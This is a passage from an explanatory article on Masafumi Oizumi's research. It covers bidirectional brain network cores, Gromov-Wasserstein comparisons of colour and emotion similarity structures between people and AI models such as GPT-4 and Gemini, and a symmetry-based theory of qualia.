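Oizumi made more progress on the search by combining it with a simpler measure. In *Bidirectionally connected cores in a mouse connectome*, Kitazono, Aoki and Oizumi (2022) looked for groups of brain regions with strong connections in both directions. A connectome is a map of the connections in a brain.

To measure how strongly two parts of a network are connected, they add up the connection strengths in each direction and take the smaller total. If the total is 3 in one direction and 1 in the other, the result is 1. If there are no connections in one direction, the result is zero. This restores the requirement for feedback that Φ* lacks. For any group of regions, they then find the division into two parts with the weakest connection between them, called the minimum cut. The group is a "complex" if its minimum cut is stronger than that of every larger group containing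 it. The term comes from IIT, but this definition uses only the wiring, not Φ.

Checking every group in a large network would be impossible, so the researchers split the whole network at its minimum cut, split each piece at its own minimum cut, and continue until only single regions remain. This procedure can't miss a complex. If the minimum cut of a larger group ran through a complex, the part of that cut inside the complex would cross no more connections than the whole cut. The complex would then be no harder to split than the larger group, which contradicts the definition of a complex. A network of seven regions requires six minimum cuts instead of 120, and the method can handle networks of several thousand regions.

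They applied it to a map with 213 regions in each half of the mouse brain. The three strongest complexes consisted mainly of isocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex. The third also contained part of the amygdala and the claustrum, a thin structure beneath the cortex that some researchers have long associated with consciousness. The next few complexes included more of the isocortex and parts of the thalamus, which exchanges signals with the cortex. The cerebellum was only weakly connected in both directions.

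The direction of connections made a large difference to the results. When the researchers ignored it and counted only the total strength of connections, the second-strongest complex contained regions from every major division of the brain except the cerebellar cortex. Many members of the strongest complexes had few or weak connections overall, so these complexes were not simply the best-connected regions.

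The result fits the common view that the cortex and thalamus are essential to consciousness and the cerebellum is not. It offers limited support for IIT in particular, because several other theories also require feedback. It also cannot show whether the mouse is conscious at a given moment, because a mouse under anaesthesia has almost the same wiring as when awake. In the University of Tokyo's press release *Pinpointing consciousness in animal brain using mouse "brain map"* (2022), Oizumi said that anatomical connections are static while consciousness changes from moment to moment. Locating consciousness would therefore require studying neural activity directly.

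### From wiring to activity

His group took that step with human data in *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness* (Taguchi, Kitazono and colleagues, 2025). They analysed functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of 352 people at rest and during seven tasks. These scans track changes in blood oxygen. The group used transfer entropy to estimate how strongly each of 232 brain regions influenced every other, then searched the resulting network for cores.

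The strongest cores lay mostly in the cortex. To test their connection with consciousness, the researchers used earlier records of whether patients' perceptions changed when doctors electrically stimulated their brains. Regions where stimulation changed perception tended to belong to strong cores, but the sample was too small for a statistically robust result. The cores were more closely associated with basic sensory and motor functions than with higher cognition. The study did not compare conscious with unconscious people, so it can't show that the cores disappear when people lose consciousness.

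The 2026 mouse study with RIKEN made that comparison at the level of single neurons. As the first section described, groups of neurons became more separate during sleep and anaesthesia. A Japan Science and Technology Agency news report, *RIKEN investigates changes in neural connections between unconscious and conscious states* (2026), adds that neurons with an intermediate number of connections drove this change, rather than the most highly connected ones.

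The groups were also spread across several brain areas, whereas fMRI studies had found them in distinct places. When the researchers averaged the activity of neighbouring neurons to imitate the lower resolution of fMRI, the groups appeared localised in their data too. Oizumi said the work had connected the small and large scales for the first time. IIT would lead one to expect this separation between groups in unconsciousness, but the study measured modularity, the degree to which a network divides into groups, and did not estimate Φ. Theories in which consciousness depends on broadcasting information across the brain could also explain the result.

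Two other projects use physics and engineering to describe how brain activity changes. A 2023 study by Shunsuke Kamiya, Oizumi and colleagues examined how hard it is for the brain to change state. According to the Oizumi Laboratory, they used fMRI data to identify the regions that contribute most to controlling these changes during different tasks. In 2024, Daiki Sekizawa, Sosuke Ito and Oizumi showed mathematically how to divide a system's thermodynamic dissipation, or irreversibility, among its rhythms. In ECoG recordings from monkeys, they found that the frequencies responsible for the dissipation varied with the state of the brain.

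## Comparison: similarity judgements of people and AI models

Φ* and Φ_G each give one number for how integrated a system is, but they don't show what its experience is like. Oizumi's laboratory studies that question by analysing people's judgements of how similar things look or feel to them, and has since applied the same method to AI models.

### Comparing colours through their relations

Two people can agree that a tomato is red even if it looks different to each of them, and neither can inspect the other's experience to check. But each can say how their own experiences relate to one another. In the University of Tokyo's press release *Is my red your red?* (2025), Oizumi gives the example that red is closer to pink than to green. His strategy is to gather as many of these relations as possible. Together they form a "qualia structure", the pattern of similarities among a person's experiences.

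Researchers usually compare two people's similarity ratings by correlating them. They pair one person's rating of how similar red and green are with the other person's rating of the same two colours, do this for every pair of colours, and check whether the ratings rise and fall together. This assumes that one person's red corresponds to the other's. In *Is my “red” your “red”?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) instead ignored the colour names and looked for the best match using the ratings alone. One person's red could therefore match the other's green, or something between orange and pink.

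### How the matching works

The search uses Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport (GWOT), which matches the items of two sets using only the distances within each set. It is related to the earth mover's distance in IIT 3.0. That measure, however, requires the distance from each item in one set to each item in the other, and nobody knows how far one person's red is from another's. GWOT looks for the matching with the lowest cost:

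GWD = min Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl.

Here D_ij is the distance between colours i and j for the first person, and D′_kl is the distance between colours k and l for the second. Γ_ik is the weight the matching gives to pairing i with k. The sum runs over every combination of i, j, k and l, and the minimum is over all possible matchings. The sum is small if colours that are close together for one person are matched with colours that are close together for the other.

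Suppose that for both people the distance from red to orange is 1, from orange to blue 4, and from red to blue 5. Matching each colour with itself gives a mismatch score of 0. Swapping red with blue creates two pairs of unequal distances, each comparing 1 with 4 and contributing (4 − 1)² = 9. The formula counts both pairs in both orders, which makes 36, and each colour carries a third of the total weight, so the score is 36 × ⅓ × ⅓ = 4. Swapping red with orange gives a score of only about 0.44, because the two colours are similar. Noisy ratings are therefore most likely to confuse neighbouring colours.

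If red things looked to the second person as blue things look to the first, and vice versa, the second person would put red 4 away from orange and blue only 1 away. The matching that best preserves the distances would then pair the first person's red with the second person's blue, revealing the inversion.

The method works only because the structure is asymmetric. If orange were equally far from red and blue, swapping red and blue would not change the distances, and the method could not choose between the two matchings. A perfectly even colour wheel would allow still more matchings, because turning it to any position would leave every distance the same.

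With 93 colours there are more than 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one matchings, far too many to check. The program starts from a random matching and improves it step by step, but it can get stuck on a poor one, so the team ran it 200 times for each comparison, with different starting points and settings, and kept the best-fitting matching. They used the colour names only afterwards, to count how many colours the program had matched correctly.

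### The colour experiment

The participants were 426 people with typical colour vision ("colour-neurotypical") and 257 colour-blind people ("colour-atypical"), most of whom probably had difficulty telling red from green. They rated online how different two colours looked, on a scale from 0 to 7. The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, but no participant rated more than 162 pairs. That is too few to reconstruct one person's structure, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 randomly chosen people at a time and compared these groups with each other. They repeated this 20 times for each kind of comparison.

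| Groups compared | Correct colour is the best match | Correct colour in top three | Correct colour in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Within each population, the ratings alone were enough to place nearly every colour at or near its counterpart, but matching between the populations largely failed.

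In one typical comparison, the two groups' distances had a correlation of 0.66, and their structures looked similar overall. The clearest difference was that greens and reds lay close together for the colour-blind group. GWOT fits all the colours at once, so a difference in one region can disrupt the matching elsewhere. The failure to match therefore does not mean that almost every colour looks different to colour-blind people. In simulations, pairs of structures with a correlation of about 0.7 produced matches ranging from near-perfect to chance level, so the matching rate is a poor measure of how different two structures are, though it is a good test of whether they correspond in detail.

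The study also does not show whether two particular people see red alike, because pooling hides differences between members of a group. Oizumi acknowledged in the press release that "we could not say anything about individual differences". Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing individuals would require more than 4,000 ratings from each person.

### Colour judgements from language models

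Oizumi and three of his co-authors had already used these ratings to test AI. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) tested two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the 93 colours. Each prompt contained no images, only two hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages, and asked for a rating from 0 to 7. The researchers averaged five runs and compared the results with the ratings of all 426 people with typical colour vision. They also tested two standard formulas for the distance between colours. RGB uses the amounts of red, green and blue light, and LAB is meant to approximate human vision.

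| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

LAB's correlation is close to GPT-4's and higher than GPT-3.5's, but its matching rate is barely above chance and far below GPT-4's. GPT-4 therefore can't simply have converted the codes into distances with one of these formulas. The researchers suggest that it learned the structure from its training data, which contain a lot of human writing about colour. A version of GPT-4 that saw patches of colour scored slightly lower than the one that read codes.

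GPT-4's 91.4% is higher than the 51% for two groups of people, but this does not show that GPT-4 matches people better than they match each other, because the GPT-4 comparison used the average of 426 people, which is less noisy than the average of 128. GPT-4 also matched only typical colour vision, and got one of 93 colours right when compared with the colour-blind participants' ratings.

The participants came from an English-speaking region and the models had probably learned mostly from English text, so a shared language may have made their judgements more similar. Kawakita and colleagues could examine only GPT-4's ratings, not its internal representations of colour, because OpenAI had not made those representations available.

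### Objects and emotions

In the laboratory's next study, *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) compared the internal states of 27 image-processing networks with human judgements of 1,854 objects. The human data came from 4.7 million trials in which people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. The researchers measured distances between the internal states that the same pictures produced in the networks' final layers.

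Correlation hardly separated the different kinds of network, most of which scored between 0.4 and 0.5, but GWOT did. Three versions of CLIP, a type of network that learns to pair images with captions, performed best. They matched around 20% of the objects, and one, a ViT-B/16 network trained on the "DataComp large" collection, reached 26.2%. Some networks trained to name objects, such as ResNet-101, matched about 10%. Networks trained on images alone, including SimCLRv2, SEER and MAE, did no better than chance.

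Takahashi and colleagues conclude that fine-grained, human-like representations depend on information from language. Their best evidence comes from three SimCLRv2 networks that were at chance after learning from images alone. Two of them reached about 10% after further training with object names. However, most of the other networks with language-based training, including several versions of CLIP, were also near chance when the researchers used the closest-fitting matching. These networks reached about 10% only when the researchers picked the matching with the most correct pairs, which requires knowing the right answers.

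Emotions were harder for the models. In *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*, Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025) asked three models that process both images and text to estimate what people would feel while watching short videos. In the first test, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rated 550 clips for 80 emotions, including nostalgia and disgust. The researchers compared its ratings with those of Japanese viewers. They also compared two halves of the viewers' ratings to see how well people agreed with each other.

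The two halves of the human group matched on 16.4% of individual clips, and Gemini matched the viewers on 2.4%, with chance at about 1%. The researchers also sorted the clips into ten emotional categories and counted any match within the right category. By this measure, the two halves matched on 66% of clips and Gemini matched the viewers on 50.5%, which is proportionally closer to the human rate. Chance was about 18%.

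The second test used 2,184 shorter clips and added OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and an open model, Molmo-7B-D, which were each given six still frames from each clip. Gemini put 54.6% of clips in the right category, GPT-4.1 45.8% and Molmo 20.3%, with chance at 15.6%. No model matched more than 2% of individual clips. The models did well when a single frame was enough to identify the emotion, as with insects or a kitten, and badly when the emotion depended on context. In one clip, a player offers a teammate a high-five and gets no response. Viewers found it awkward, but Gemini predicted interest and admiration.

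Newer models have since superseded GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so these scores do not describe what current systems can do.

### What a match shows about experience

In the 2025 paper, Kawakita and colleagues regard a structural match as necessary for two people to have the same experience, but not sufficient. They illustrate this with the GPT-4 result, since GPT-4 would see colours much as people do if matching structures were enough. IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, an essay on this research, raises the same difficulty by pointing to language models that estimate colour similarities accurately and to imaginary human "zombies".

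Other critics doubt that such ratings reveal anything about qualia. In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, Bosten and Franklin (2025) make this objection to Moriguchi and colleagues' related study of children and adults. They also argue that noisier ratings from the younger children could explain the apparent differences between age groups. Noise is a less likely explanation for the Tokyo result, because the colour-blind groups matched each other slightly better than the typical groups did.

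The GPT-4 result raises a further doubt about the human data. If a model can reproduce the structure from text, people might also be drawing on what they know about colour words when they rate colours. According to the 2025 paper, ratings may reflect conceptual knowledge as well as experience. However, colour-blind people learn the same words as everyone else and still rate reds as similar to greens, so human ratings must depend at least partly on what people can see.

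Even so, what people can tell apart may not reveal how their experiences feel to them. If someone's experiences differed from everyone else's in a way that preserved every similarity, their ratings would be normal, and no analysis of those ratings could reveal the difference. Whether such a person is possible depends on whether an experience has any quality beyond its relations to other experiences, which Oizumi and his co-authors leave open. Those who think it has no such quality can take a match between two people's ratings as strong evidence that they see alike. To avoid saying the same of GPT-4, they need a separate reason to think that people are conscious and GPT-4 is not.

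### Symmetry and the quality of experience

Similarity ratings show that hues form a circle and musical pitches a spiral, but they don't show why. In *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* (2026), Oizumi, Lim and Kanai propose that these shapes come from symmetries in how the brain processes its inputs. They assume that similarities among experiences mirror similarities among the brain states behind them.

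A symmetry, in this sense, is a family of changes that leave something important the same. A cat is still a cat wherever it appears in a picture. A network is "equivariant" if changing the input changes the network's state in a corresponding way:

f(g·x) = ρ(g)·f(x),

where x is the input, g is the change, f is the network, and ρ(g) is the corresponding change in its state. Edge detection is a simple example. Shifting a picture to the right and then tracing its edges gives the same result as tracing the edges first and then shifting them.

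Equivariance sorts the network's states into "orbits". One orbit contains the states for a cat at every position, and another contains those for a dog. The orbits, together with the space of identities they represent, form what mathematicians call a principal bundle. In the theory, the orbit determines what someone perceives, such as a cat, and the place on the orbit determines a variable attribute, such as being on the left. The type of symmetry helps distinguish the senses. Changes of hue eventually lead back to the starting colour, so their orbits are circles, whereas changes of pitch can continue upwards without returning.

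The theory predicts which parts of experience people share. The basic shape of an orbit follows from the symmetry, so it should be the same in everyone whose brain has learned that symmetry. Relations between identities depend on learning and can vary, so one person might find M most like W while another finds V most like W. Oizumi and colleagues suggest using GWOT to test both claims.

The theory does not require hues to be evenly spaced around their circle, so it does not imply the ties that would make GWOT fail. It is an idealisation, however, and the authors expect real brains to be only approximately equivariant. They present colour and pitch as plausible rather than established examples, and the paper contains no new data.

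The symmetry theory also departs from IIT, the theory Oizumi helped to write in 2014. IIT traces the quality of experience to causal interactions within a recurrent system. In the symmetry theory, the structure comes from symmetries in the input, and a feed-forward network can learn it. IIT would attribute the spatial feel of vision to grid-like connections in the brain, and the symmetry theory to how the brain handles shifted and rotated images. The paper leaves open how the two accounts are related.

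### Statements on machine consciousness

According to IIT 3.0, a feed-forward network would be unconscious even if it had the right symmetries. The 2026 paper avoids directly contradicting this by covering only systems that researchers already have independent reason to consider conscious. Oizumi, Lim and Kanai do not claim that having the symmetries makes an artificial or biological system conscious, or that consciousness requires them.

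Oizumi's most direct statement about current AI is in the 2025 colour paper, where he and his co-authors write, "we do not claim that LLMs are conscious". Their reason is that structural correspondence is not enough, which fits the 2014 paper's argument that behaviour cannot settle whether a system is conscious. Both statements are compatible with a language model being conscious. Tononi's group in Wisconsin drew the firmer conclusion about conventional computers.

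His researchmap profile also lists an invited talk at an event called Singularity Salon in 2018 and an article from July of that year, but gives no title for either. The article's volume, issue and date match an issue of the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, but these details don't show what the article was about. None of the statements described here addresses AI welfare, AI risk or regulation.
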